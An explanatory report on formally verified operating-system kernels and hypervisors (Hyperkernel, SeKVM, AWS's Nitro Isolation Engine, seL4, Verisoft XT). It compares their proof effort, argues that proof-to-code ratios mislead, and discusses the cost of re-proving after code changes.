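Programs on Hyperkernel have to do work that a normal kernel does for them. They choose which page or process number to use, and they extend page tables one level at a time with separate system calls. When a process dies, other programs must free its pages one by one before the kernel will remove it. The Unix calls fork, which copies a process, and exec, which loads a new program into one, do too much for a finite handler, so Hyperkernel has a call that creates a process with three pages. Libraries do the copying and loading.

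These libraries hide much of the inconvenience. The team ran xv6's utilities and shell on Hyperkernel, as well as a file system, a network stack and a web server. But the libraries are unverified, so some bugs move from the kernel into them. Nelson and colleagues looked at eight bugs that xv6's developers had fixed over a year and a half. Five could not occur in Hyperkernel. The other three were in the code that loads programs, and could still occur in the libraries, where they would harm only the affected process.

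The kernel also lacks threads, shared memory, Unix permissions and multicore support. The method doesn't suit most existing kernels. Nelson and colleagues note that seL4's interface is not finite either, because withdrawing a capability can mean processing an unlimited number of others derived from it.

Hyperkernel uses the processor's virtualization hardware to give the kernel its own address space, in which every virtual address equals its physical address. The solver therefore doesn't have to model address translation, but system calls are slower and the start-up code is larger. The proof doesn't cover the start-up code, the assembly code that saves and restores registers, or the last stage of compilation to machine code. The team wrote separate tools to check for some of the possible errors in these parts, such as a stack overflow.

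The work took "several researchers about a year", according to Nelson and colleagues. The paper has seven authors, so the total may be anywhere from about 3 to 7 person-years. Most of the time went into experiments with the design. The team wrote a version in Rust and abandoned it, then wrote one in C with a conventional memory layout, which made reasoning about the kernel's pointers too complicated, before arriving at the final design. With the libraries in place, one team member could verify a new system call within an hour, as long as the general properties stayed the same. Z3 checks the whole kernel in about 15 minutes on eight cores. Almost all the effort went into finding an interface that the solver could handle, and another kernel with different functions would need a new search.

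Newer solver-based tools relax the restriction. In Verus, the developer states an invariant for each loop, and the solver checks that one pass through the loop preserves it, so the number of iterations no longer matters. Chen and colleagues took this approach in Atmosphere, a Rust microkernel they verified with Verus. It requires the developer to find and write the loop invariants, which Hyperkernel's programmers didn't need.

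### SeKVM: proving a small part of a large hypervisor

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, has more than 2 million lines of code if Linux itself is included, far more than anyone has ever verified. Li and colleagues at Columbia University avoided verifying most of it by splitting KVM into a small core, KCore, and a large remainder, KServ, which includes the Linux kernel. KCore has 3,400 lines of C and 400 lines of assembly, and uses a cryptography library that others had already verified.

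Arm processors have an extra privilege level for hypervisors, and the team ran KCore there and KServ at a lower level. KServ provides the complicated features of KVM, such as virtual devices, but it can reach a virtual machine's memory or registers only through KCore. KCore also maintains the nested page tables, which translate what appear to be physical addresses inside a virtual machine into real ones. So if KCore is correct, an attacker who takes over Linux still cannot read the virtual machines' data.

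The team proved KCore functionally correct with layers like those of CertiKOS, then used the specification to prove confidentiality and integrity as forms of noninterference. Confidentiality means that a virtual machine's private data cannot affect how KServ or the other virtual machines behave. Integrity means that they cannot affect how a virtual machine behaves when it works on its own data. Both proofs assume nothing about what KServ and the other virtual machines do.

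CertiKOS-style layers were not quite enough for this. Suppose KCore has to give virtual machine A access to page 7. A faulty version first writes page 8 into A's page table and then corrects it to page 7, while holding the table's lock. No other KCore code can see the mistake without the lock, so a CertiKOS proof counts the whole operation as a single step with the right result, and the faulty version passes. But the MMU reads page tables without taking any lock. If page 8 belongs to virtual machine B, a program in A running on another core could read B's data before the correction. Li and colleagues changed the layers so that the specification records every write that another core could observe, and the faulty version can no longer be proved correct.

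Strict noninterference would also forbid normal use of a hypervisor. When a virtual machine sends encrypted data over the network, the data passes through KServ, and that data depends on the secret. The specification therefore replaces data that a virtual machine releases on purpose with numbers that cannot depend on the secret. Any dependence that remains is a leak, and the proof fails.

These noninterference proofs exposed most of the bugs the team found in its first version of KCore. The code had met its specification, but the specification was insecure. A project that proves only functional correctness can miss such mistakes, and mC2 had no proof that virtual machines cannot read or alter each other's data.

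Verifying SeKVM took 2 person-years. That figure probably leaves out some of the design work, because the split of KVM built on an earlier paper by two members of the team and another colleague. The team also had a head start on the method because it included Ronghui Gu, the first author of both CertiKOS papers. The proof assumes that the compiler and the team's model of the Arm processor are correct, and it does not cover side channels, such as timing leaks. It also does not guarantee availability, because KServ can stop running a virtual machine altogether.

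SeKVM's users give up much less than Hyperkernel's. SeKVM runs unmodified operating systems on several cores and keeps KVM's device support. In most application benchmarks it was less than 10% slower than running without a hypervisor. The largest slowdown relative to ordinary KVM came when a virtual machine sent bulk data over the network, because each packet needed an extra call to KCore. By contrast, the Verisoft XT project tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor nearly unmodified and, according to Li and colleagues, verified 20% of the code.

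### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS took a similar approach for a commercial product. Since 2017 the Nitro Hypervisor has isolated customers' virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 service, but it also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and AWS did not design it for verification. According to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, AWS moved the critical isolation logic into a separate Nitro Isolation Engine. AWS wrote the engine in Rust and planned it for verification from the start, whereas KCore came from existing C code.

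The design follows the separation kernel, which the computer scientist John Rushby proposed in 1981. A separation kernel enforces the boundaries between compartments and leaves every other decision to software outside it. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory they get and when they run. But it now has fewer privileges, and it must send the engine a request for any operation on a virtual machine's memory, registers or devices. The engine checks each request before carrying it out.

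AWS did the main proof in Isabelle/HOL, as the seL4 team had. The engineers used a subset of Rust without some advanced features, such as dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses which function to call at run time. They defined the meaning of this subset in Isabelle and wrote a contract for each function in separation logic, which suits programs that use pointers. Each contract also requires the function to terminate without a runtime error.

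Such contracts can be long even for simple cases. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that asks the engine to switch it on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns an error and changes nothing. The contract still has to describe all the relevant state, specify that nothing else changes, and account for the checks the engine has already made.

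For confidentiality and integrity, the team used a simpler specification in which each hypercall is one step, and connected it to the detailed one by refinement. Confidentiality means that two states that look the same to an observer before a step also look the same after it. A program that sets a public register to 1 only when a private register holds a certain value would break this rule, because the observer could learn something about the private value.

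Mulligan (2025) reported in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that, in addition to the Isabelle proof, AWS had verified the engine's locks and other concurrency primitives with Verus and with Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs. AWS has also released its Isabelle tools as an open-source library, AutoCorrode, so other projects could reuse that part of the work.

### What AWS has proved so far

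The engine's Isabelle models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when Mulligan announced it in December 2025, and had grown to about 330,000 by mid-2026. Specifications of the processor, the Rust code and the security properties make up much of the total, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*. An off-the-shelf laptop could check the version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour.

Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", and gave as examples virtual machine creation, memory mapping and the handling of aborts, which are faults such as an access to an unmapped address. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list narrower coverage for AWS's proof. It included the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management for guests, various utility calls, and part of the code that handles aborts. It did not yet cover the management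 of PCI devices, such as network cards, or the virtual interrupt controller.

AWS made the engine generally available on all Graviton5 instances in June 2026, before the proof covered all of it. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the verified part as the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and says that testing covers the areas AWS has not yet verified. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Devices are a significant gap for isolation, because a misconfigured device that can write directly to memory may bypass the page tables.

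AWS's announcements and the conference abstract don't state how many lines of Rust the engine has, how many people worked on it or how long they took. Eleven people signed the abstract, but others may have contributed. At the speed of the seL4 refinement proofs, 14,000 to 18,000 lines per person-year, 330,000 lines would take about 18 to 24 person-years. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, because AWS used different automation and its total includes models and specifications. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would at least let them count the lines of Rust.

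### The projects side by side

The effort figures below come from the teams themselves, and only the seL4 team has said which of its numbers are counts and which are estimates. The table gives the most inclusive published figure and notes narrower ones where they exist. What each team proved matters as much as the person-years. The SeKVM team spent 2 person-years proving a security theorem about 3,800 lines of code. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on refinement proofs, which established functional correctness for about twice as much code, and the security proofs came later.

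| Project | Code proved | Property proved | Main things left out | Published effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines of C | Functional correctness | Several cores, assembly and start-up code, compiler | 20 py with tools; 11 py for the two refinement proofs |
| mC2, built with CertiKOS | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | Functional correctness on several cores; every system call returns | Start-up code, some drivers, security between virtual machines | 4 py with the earlier sequential kernel; 2 py for the concurrent extension |
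| Hyperkernel | 50 handlers in a kernel of 7,419 lines of C and assembly | Functional correctness of the handlers; memory isolation between processes | Several cores, start-up and register-saving code, final compilation step | "Several researchers about a year" |
| SeKVM | 3,800 lines of C and assembly (KCore) | Functional correctness of KCore; confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | Side channels, availability, compiler | 2 py for verification |
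| Nitro Isolation Engine | Not stated in AWS's announcements | Functional correctness of the covered calls; confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | PCI devices, virtual interrupt controller, part of abort handling, compiler | Not stated in AWS's announcements |

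## Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

People often compare verified systems by their proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of verified code. On his microkerneldude blog in 2025, Gernot Heiser reproduced a typical table of these ratios from a recent peer-reviewed paper that he chose not to name.

| System | Verification tool | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle/HOL | 20 |
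| CertiKOS | Coq | 15 |
| SeKVM | Coq | 7 |
| Ironclad | Dafny | 5 |
| Unnamed system A | Verus | 10 |
| Unnamed system B | Verus | 7.5 |

Dafny, like Verus, passes proof obligations to an automatic solver. Heiser argues that the proof-to-code ratio means very little, although the table seems to show that a line of verified code now needs a third or a quarter as much proof as it did for seL4, and that less proof is needed with solvers than with proof assistants. He has an interest in the ratio because he helped create seL4, which has the worst one in the table, but most of his argument doesn't depend on his authority.

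### What people count

The ratio for a single kernel depends on which lines are counted. Dividing seL4's 165,000 handwritten lines of refinement proof by all 8,700 lines of C gives 19. Dividing the 200,000 lines that include libraries and generated proofs by the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers gives 27. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of proof engineering, attributes 480,000 lines to the initial correctness proofs, but that count includes the later security proofs. Dividing it by 8,700 gives about 55.

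Ratios also depend on whether specifications count as proof. According to the same survey, the original CompCert compiler had about 35,000 lines of Coq, of which 13% were the compiler and 87% were specifications and proofs. The resulting ratio of 6.7 is close to SeKVM's 7 only because specifications are counted as proof. The table's figure of 7.5 for system B is no more reliable, since Heiser obtained fuller counts that give a ratio of 2.3.

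A line of proof also represents different amounts of work in different tools. In Isabelle it is often one step of an argument, while in Verus it may be a loop invariant or a hint, and the solver fills in the steps.

### Longer specifications for the same code

Heiser's main objection would remain even if everyone counted lines the same way. His example is a function that sorts a list of integers in increasing order. The table below shows three specifications for it, each stricter than the one above, where n is the length of the input.

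| What the specification requires | A wrong result it still allows |
|---|---|
| The output is a sorted list of n integers | 0, 1, …, n − 1, whatever the input was |
| Also, every number in the output occurs in the input | 0, 0, 1 for the input 1, 0, 1 |
| Also, every number occurs as often in the output as in the input | None |

The code is the same in all three cases, but a stricter specification is longer and needs a longer proof, so the ratio rises. A team that proves only that the output is sorted gets the lowest ratio, but a useless function could also satisfy its theorem.

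Many sorting algorithms satisfy the strictest specification, and some take far more code than others. Heiser expects longer code to need a longer proof in a proof assistant, but thinks length may matter less with a solver. If the proof grows more slowly than the code, the longer program gets a better ratio for meeting the same specification.

The seL4 team's work shows the same effect as the sorting example. Its integrity and confidentiality proofs strengthened the kernel's guarantees but raised its proof-to-code ratio, because they added many thousands of lines of proof while the C code hardly changed. Adding the security theorem that the mC2 proof lacks would raise the CertiKOS ratio too.

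### Proof size and the square of the statement

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) looks for a predictor of proof size other than code size. It compares the size of each lemma's statement with the size of its proof, using 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of Isabelle proof from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other large software proofs. Matichuk's doctoral thesis, *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), describes the method in more detail.

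The size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions it needs, including those that its definitions need. Suppose stating A takes 100 definitions and stating B takes 200 different ones. If C means "not A or not B", its size is 303, because C itself, "not" and "or" also count. If E means "either B or C but not both", its size is only 305, because the definitions that B and C share count once.

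The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove a lemma and every lemma it relies on in the same project. If one lemma takes 11 lines and a second takes 3 lines and uses the first, their sizes are 11 and 14. Lemmas from existing libraries do not count.

Some statements mention more than they need. A lemma might name the entire seL4 specification although it would hold for any specification at all, and its size is then in the thousands while its proof is trivial. The team therefore also calculated an idealised size, which leaves out any definition whose content the proof never uses. Within each project, it then fitted a curve of the form

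proof size = a × (statement size)² + b × (statement size) + c.

The table below gives R² (the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for) and the fitted value of a for the idealised sizes.

| Project | Lemmas | R², full size | R², idealised size | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4: invariants of the abstract specification | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.043 |
| seL4: design proof | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.017 |
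| seL4: integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| seL4: confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| JinjaThreads, a model of a Java dialect | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.117 |
| A verified solver for logical formulas | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.1 |

For the seL4 invariants, the curve gives about 5,300 lines of proof for a statement of size 400 and about 24,000 for one of size 800, so doubling the statement's size takes between four and five times as much proof. Straight lines and exponential curves fitted badly, and adding a cubic term made almost no difference.

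According to Matichuk, a software proof has to check each of n properties against each of k pieces of code, which takes roughly n × k steps. Both numbers grow in a larger kernel, as the seL4 team found with its invariants.

A lemma's proof size includes the lemmas beneath it, so many of the 15,018 points share lines of proof and are not independent. The curve also differs greatly between projects. The main theorem about the logical solver has an idealised size of 57 and needs 21,788 lines of proof, while the main integrity theorem has a size of 1,083 and needs 8,116. Even within the seL4 work, the coefficient a varies sevenfold. Statement size can therefore explain why one lemma needs more proof than another in the same project, but it can't be used to compare projects.

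The pattern does not hold for every kind of proof either. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein and colleagues, describes a later study of Isabelle's public archive that found a good quadratic fit (R² above 0.7) for only about 50 of some 200 articles. The articles that fitted best were mostly about software verification. Matichuk also notes that no formula can work in general, because a programmer could write a short program whose correctness depends on Fermat's Last Theorem.

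### From proof size to effort

Staples and colleagues report that effort rises linearly with lines of proof, and Klein and colleagues give the figures. A linear fit accounts for 91% of the variation in person-weeks across six seL4 proofs and three specifications, and 93% across 24 individual contributions. The slopes are quite different, partly because the second fit counts every line a person changed, not just the lines in the finished proof.

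If effort grows in proportion to proof size, and proof size grows with the square of the statement's size, then a specification twice as long would take about four times as much work to prove. Klein and colleagues say only that their results seem to indicate this, because the studies measured different things. One counted definitions in lemmas, while the other counted lines and weeks for whole proofs, and nobody has shown that the number of definitions grows in proportion to the length of a specification.

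The argument also suggests why small systems tend to have low proof-to-code ratios. For individual calls in seL4's interface, the length of the specification grows roughly linearly with the length of the C code. If that held for whole systems, proof size would grow with the square of code size, so a kernel twice as big would have twice the ratio, even if the same team worked on it with the same skill and tools.

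### Ranking the systems again

Heiser published the line counts behind the ratios, shown below in thousands of lines. This report adds the last column, which divides each proof's line count by the square of its specification's. The result is 165 ÷ 4.9² = 6.9 for seL4 and 95 ÷ 1.4² = 48 for CertiKOS. If proof size grew with the square of specification size, a lower result would mean less proof for a task of the same difficulty.

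| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed system A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 14 |
| Unnamed system B | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

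seL4 ranks last by the usual proof-to-code ratio. By the measure in the table's last column, it ranks third, behind Ironclad and system B, and first among the three systems verified in proof assistants, while CertiKOS drops to last by a wide margin. Dividing proof size by the square of code size instead gives nearly equal values of 2.3, 2.2 and 1.7 for seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM.

These figures don't show that the seL4 team was more efficient. The gap between seL4 and SeKVM is about 20%, while the equivalent number varied sevenfold between parts of seL4. A team also gets a lower number if it describes the same behaviour in a longer specification. This favours seL4, which has the longest specification in the table, much as the usual ratio favours systems with a lot of simple code.

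The counts are not comparable either. Heiser's 1,400 lines of specification for CertiKOS appear to be the 450 lines that Gu and colleagues give for the system calls plus their 943-line hardware model. His 95,000 lines of proof match their 50,000 lines of proof scripts plus 45,000 lines of specifications, definitions, lemmas and invariants. Counting only the proof scripts would lower the CertiKOS score to 26, while counting only the 450 lines for system calls as specification would raise it to about 470. System B's score is just as uncertain. If the original table's ratio of 7.5 were right for the same amount of code, the score would be about 6.5, the same as seL4's.

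With only six systems, two of them anonymous, a change to one count can alter the ranking. Heiser warns against reading too much into so few points. He draws one curve through seL4 and SeKVM and another through Ironclad and system B, and estimates from them that solvers have a fivefold advantage, though he doesn't claim that the curves predict anything. The advantage is closer to threefold by the scores in the table. Matichuk and colleagues studied only proofs written in a proof assistant, so the quadratic pattern may not apply to solvers. System A, with 600 lines of specification, fits neither curve. Heiser suspects that fixed effort, which a purely quadratic curve leaves out, dominates in a system that small.

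### Splitting a system into parts

If proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, larger systems quickly become impractical to verify. The two refinement proofs for seL4 took 11 person-years. A kernel with ten times the specification would take a hundred times as much work, or 1,100 person-years. Matichuk similarly expects tens of millions of lines of proof for a system with 100,000 lines of code.

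The obvious remedy is to divide the system into modules and verify each one separately. Suppose that verifying a specification of size S costs V = a × S². Splitting it into k equal and independent parts gives each part a specification of size S/k, so one part costs

a × (S/k)² = V/k²,

and all k parts together cost

k × V/k² = V/k.

Ten independent modules, each as complex as seL4, would then take 110 person-years instead of 1,100.

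Heiser calls this vastly oversimplified and names three things it leaves out. First, real modules differ in size. If one of two modules holds 90% of the specification, the total effort is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the original, not half. Second, the modules' specifications add up to more than the specification of the whole, because each module needs a description of what it offers the others. If this multiplies the total length by g, the effort becomes g² × V/k. If splitting a system into two equal modules makes the specifications 50% longer in total, the effort is 2.25 ÷ 2, or about 12% more than without the split. Third, someone has to prove that the modules together satisfy the specification of the whole system.

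CertiKOS comes closest to a practical test of splitting a kernel into layers. The split added to the 45,000 lines that accompany its proof scripts, many of which describe the interfaces between layers. The low total effort suggests that the split was worthwhile, although the team's head start also reduced the effort.

Heiser doubts that the same approach would make seL4 much less work to verify. He jokes that a microkernel is "the black gunk that's left" after its designers remove everything easy. The remaining code is so interconnected that much of the proof concerns invariants spanning the whole kernel, such as those seL4 relies on for its check before reusing a page.

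In Heiser's experience, other systems that claim to be like seL4 but simpler have always simplified the model in a way that sacrifices generality, performance or both. Hyperkernel, with its finite interface, is an example. Heiser did not expect anyone to verify a kernel like seL4 at much lower cost soon, and he thought it even less likely that solvers would verify one that complex. Chen and colleagues published a solver-based proof of a whole microkernel, Atmosphere, later that year. Whether it contradicts him depends on how strong its specification is compared with seL4's, which a proof-to-code ratio does not measure.

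### Where the ratio still helps, and what to use instead

The ratio is informative when the code, the theorem and the tool all stay the same. For his thesis, for example, Matichuk wrote new automation for Isabelle and used it to redo some of the existing seL4 refinement proofs, which became much shorter. Because the kernel and its specification did not change, the drop in proof size measures what the automation saved. A team can also use its own past ratio to make a rough forecast for a similar module, or to judge how much proof text it will have to store, check and repair.

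Reported effort is a better measure for comparing projects, provided that the team says what the total includes. Proof size is only a rough proxy for effort. The seL4 refinement proofs came to about 15,000 lines per person-year and SeKVM's to about 12,000, while CertiKOS reached about 24,000 if its 95,000 lines cover the same work as its 4 person-years. Proof size is an even weaker proxy when people don't write the proof. The xv6 proof that researchers built with AI agents has about 190 written lines of proof for every line of code, far more than seL4, but that ratio alone doesn't show how much human work the proof took.

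A useful comparison also needs a plain-language statement of the theorem, a list of the parts of the system it leaves out, and the absolute sizes of the specification and the code. Statement size is useful for forecasts because a team can measure it as soon as the definitions exist. Idealised size fits best but is available only after the proof is finished, although Klein and colleagues suggest that an experienced proof engineer could remove the obviously irrelevant definitions beforehand. They also recommend that new projects record which proofs each person works on, so that researchers can match effort to individual kernel functions. The seL4 records are not detailed enough for that.

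## Re-proving after the code changes

Most of the effort figures so far are for the first proof of one version of a kernel. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification would fail because software changes. In a passage quoted by Donaldson (2026), they wrote that a determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it were sure to remain stable, but that people have to maintain and modify real programs. They saw no reason to believe that a modified program would be any easier to verify than the original, and they didn't expect a proof to carry over even to a program that differed by a single line.

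Redoing seL4's refinement proofs from scratch for every new version would take another 11 person-years each time. The seL4 team changed the kernel repeatedly during and after the original proof, and Klein and colleagues reported how much effort several of those changes took.

### What a change breaks

How much of seL4's proof a change breaks depends on whether it starts in the C code, in the specifications or in an invariant.

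If a programmer rewrites one C function to run faster without changing what it does, both specifications stay the same, so the design proof and the security proofs about the abstract specification still hold. The rewrite breaks only the proof that the function matches its counterpart in the executable specification. Proofs about the function's callers rely on that theorem, not on the function's code, so they hold again once someone re-proves the theorem.

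Adding a system call affects more of the proof. The team has to describe the call in the abstract specification, add it to the Haskell prototype and write it in C, then prove that each version refines the one above it. They also have to prove that the call preserves every existing invariant. If it adds a data structure with its own invariants, they have to prove that every existing operation preserves those too, even though the code for those operations hasn't changed.

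Changing an existing invariant is often the worst case. The old proofs show that each operation preserves the old version, and many of them also use it as a premise. The operations may not preserve a stronger version, and proofs that relied on the old version may fail with a weaker one.

Matichuk's rough count is n properties times k pieces of code. With 150 invariants and, say, 200 functions, that makes 30,000 combinations. Adding a function creates 150 more, and adding an invariant creates 200 more. The prover can handle many of these automatically, but people have to find the ones it can't and work out why.

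Work on the code can also lead to changes in its specifications. While proving the C code correct, the seL4 team made 44 changes to the two specifications to simplify the proof and another 34 to record limits of the implementation, such as the largest identifier an address space can have. The team had already connected those specifications in the design proof, so some of the work on the original proof was re-proving.

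### What changes to seL4 cost

The table lists the changes for which Klein and colleagues give a figure. The last column compares each figure with the 11 person-years (132 person-months) that the two refinement proofs took.

| Change | Size of the change | Proof effort | Share of 11 py |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day of programming | 2–3 days | About 0.1% |
| New call that combines a short sequence of existing calls | 1 day to design and program | Under 0.25 pm | Under 0.2% |
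| Scheduler change for confidentiality | Not stated | 1.8 pm | 1% |
| Fast path for common messages | A substantial optimisation | 5 pm | 4% |
| New way of managing the scheduler's queue | Small edits in almost every place that deals with the scheduler | 9 pm | 7% |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 py | 9% |
| Deterministic abstract specification | Almost no C code | 18.5 pm | 14% |
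| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified and 37% added | 1.5–2 py | 14–18% |

The figures for the fast path, the scheduler change for confidentiality and the deterministic specification come from the team's weekly records. Klein and colleagues present most of the other figures as experience and say they cannot quantify how much effort changes take in general.

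They also report larger shares for two of the changes, 17% for reply capabilities and 32% for the interrupts and page tables. Both percentages imply a base of about 5 or 6 person-years, presumably because the team compared each change with the effort up to that point, not with the final total.

Re-proving after local optimisations that don't affect observable behaviour always took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The proof could also save work, as when the team used what they knew from the invariants to cut the programmers' optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

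Adding the fast path also didn't change the specification of the kernel's behaviour, and the repairs were mainly to the C proof. The work took much longer than for a small optimisation because the team had to extend its verification framework to handle the fast path. One experienced engineer did it part-time over seven months.

The addition of reply capabilities shows that a small code change can require a lot of new proof. When one program requests a service from another and waits, the receiver needs authority to reply. After finishing the design proof, the team decided to have the kernel create a single-use capability for this as it delivers the message, and delete it as soon as the receiver replies. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many conditions, so the kernel had previously done it only in carefully limited circumstances. Now it happened in the middle of message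 passing, and the team had to prove those conditions on many new paths through the code. Some conditions did not hold on those paths, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants, and each changed invariant required new proofs for the whole kernel.

The interrupts and page tables were a much larger addition, but needed only minor adjustments to existing invariants. Most of the work was proving that every operation preserved the new invariants. Relative to the amount of code involved, reply capabilities took roughly five times as much re-proving.

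The new way of managing the scheduler's queue had a similar effect on a smaller scale. When a thread stopped to wait for a message, the original kernel left it in the queue of threads that are ready to run, because it would probably be ready again soon. The scheduler removed the waiting threads later, and in the worst case had to go through every thread in the system. After the change, the queue holds only threads that can run, which is a new invariant about the whole kernel. The change also broke a few old invariants. The proof work took 9 person-months in total.

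Making the abstract specification deterministic took more than twice as much work, spread over about ten months, though it hardly changed the C code. A software company that tracked only changes to its code would not have predicted this work.

### How the seL4 team controls changes

After each commit (a saved change to the project's shared files), an automated system checks all the proofs, much as regression tests check whether a change has broken existing software. It shows the team which parts of the proof need repair. People have to make the repairs, but they don't have to look through the proofs that still hold.

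According to Ringer and colleagues, checking the proofs of a large project can take from tens of minutes to several days, which delays people waiting to learn whether a repair worked. Rechecking only the proofs that a change could affect reduces the wait. A tool that does this for Coq was up to ten times faster than checking everything from scratch when tested on the revision histories of several large projects.

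The kernel programmers usually try out changes in an experimental version. Adding a change to the main version commits the project to redoing proofs, so they first discuss with the verification team whether the change's benefit justifies the work. Some improvements wait for years or are never added.

The fast path, for example, delivered a message in 224 processor cycles before verification, and the fixes that the proof required raised this to 259. Further optimisation brought the verified version down to 227, but the team's best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues say that nothing fundamental prevents them from verifying the remaining optimisations. The best code for the fast path depends on the processor and keeps changing, and each further optimisation gains less but still takes work to prove.

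The team made a similar choice about how long the kernel can delay an interrupt. The first analysis found worst cases of around a second. Changes to the kernel cut the guaranteed limit to 481 microseconds, though some of them did not yet have proofs. Klein and colleagues thought a limit about ten times lower was achievable, but the kernel would have had to pause safely in the middle of more of its complex operations. Each new pausing point would have needed invariants, most of them hard to prove, so they accepted the longer delay.

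These decisions make the figures in the table look better than they would for a kernel whose developers made changes freely, because the team had reason to avoid the changes that take the most work to re-prove. Ringer and colleagues quote a 2013 review by two of the kernel's designers, Kevin Elphinstone and Gernot Heiser, which calls the proof "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel".

Klein and colleagues report that a verified kernel needs no fixes for implementation bugs, which removes one common reason for changing code. This applies only to code the proof covers, and only if the proof's assumptions hold, so the assembly and start-up code could still need such fixes.

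### Verisoft XT and code that others keep changing

The seL4 team could decide when its kernel changed, while researchers in Verisoft XT, a German project that worked with Microsoft and ended in 2010, tried to verify commercial software that its makers were still developing. One group worked on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor, which has about 100,000 lines of code, and another on PikeOS, a hypervisor for aircraft and other embedded systems that is roughly a tenth of that size. Both used VCC, an SMT-based verifier for C, and neither could redesign the code to make it easier to verify.

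*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to handle code changes, a problem the group met while verifying PikeOS. A team can apply every production change to the copy it is verifying, which means repeatedly adapting annotations and proofs. Or it can freeze one version and verify that, but then the theorems do not apply to the product until someone adapts all the annotations to the current code in one big step.

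The group at first updated its copy of the code to follow production, but this took time away from verifying anything new, and the group later stopped updating the copy. Baumann and colleagues see a balance to strike between the two approaches, because a production change can also simplify the code and make it easier to verify. They do not claim to have found the right balance. They conclude that verification will fit into normal software development only if re-proving takes less effort, for example by reusing more of the annotations.

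Part of the difficulty was that VCC did not distinguish annotations that state what the software must do from those that only help the solver. Developers must preserve the first kind when the code changes, but may freely rewrite or delete the second. Whoever updated the proof therefore had to work out which was which, and a mistake could weaken the theorem without anyone noticing.

The PikeOS group's decision to freeze its code doesn't explain what happened to Hyper-V. *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* (Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz) reports that when the project ended, the researchers had verified crucial and difficult parts of the product but were still far from a theory, even on paper, of why a whole multicore hypervisor is correct. *Verisoft XT Semantics Stack* (Baumann, 2018) lists the gaps, which included the order in which processor cores see one another's writes, the MMU's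 cached address translations, programs that mix C with assembly, and the correctness of the compiler for concurrent code.

Baumann also says that the project verified large portions of code. This is consistent with the 20% of Hyper-V that Li and colleagues report as verified, which would be more than twice the size of seL4. We can therefore learn little from the Hyper-V work about whether a changed program is as hard to verify as a new one. The PikeOS work is better evidence that constant change can use up the time a team has for its first proof, although Baumann and colleagues don't say how many person-months the updates took.

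### Why solver-based proofs break after unrelated edits

In a proof assistant, the work needed to re-prove code after a change depends mainly on how many theorems the change affects. With an SMT-based verifier, a proof can also fail after an edit that doesn't affect its theorem.

The cause is how solvers handle statements about all values of something. Suppose the verifier gives the solver the fact that, for every page p, owner(p) is a valid process. There are far too many pages to try them all, so the solver applies the fact only when a matching expression appears. If the query mentions owner(7), the solver applies the fact to page 7. That may introduce new expressions, which match other facts, and so on. The solver cannot complete the proof if the expression it needs never appears, and it runs out of time if too many expressions appear.

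Whether the solver finds a proof depends on how the query is written as well as on what it means. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can change what the solver tries first, and Donaldson reports that such edits can make a successful proof fail or time out. A function's query usually also contains definitions from other parts of the program, so a developer may break the function's proof without editing the function.

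The PikeOS group had encountered the same problem with VCC. The tool could not prove that an integer equal to 1 exists unless the user added a hint telling the solver which expressions to match. The order of the assertions, or even of the loop invariants, could also affect whether a proof succeeded.

AWS has had this problem in production software. It has used Dafny heavily and helped develop it, and it has identified unstable proofs as something that held back Dafny's adoption. Donaldson relays reports from AWS engineers that verified code stopped passing after small, seemingly unrelated edits. When AWS verified its authorization engine, which decides whether a request is permitted, the problem grew with the amount of code until it delayed deployments. Donaldson gives no failure rates or hours of work, so the reports don't establish how much work the problem adds to a change.

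Scripts for proof assistants can be fragile too. Ringer and colleagues describe Coq proofs in which assumptions are named automatically. A small change to the theorem may change the names, and later steps that use the old ones then fail. Developers can prevent this by choosing the names themselves, and a failing script is easier to diagnose than a failed solver query.

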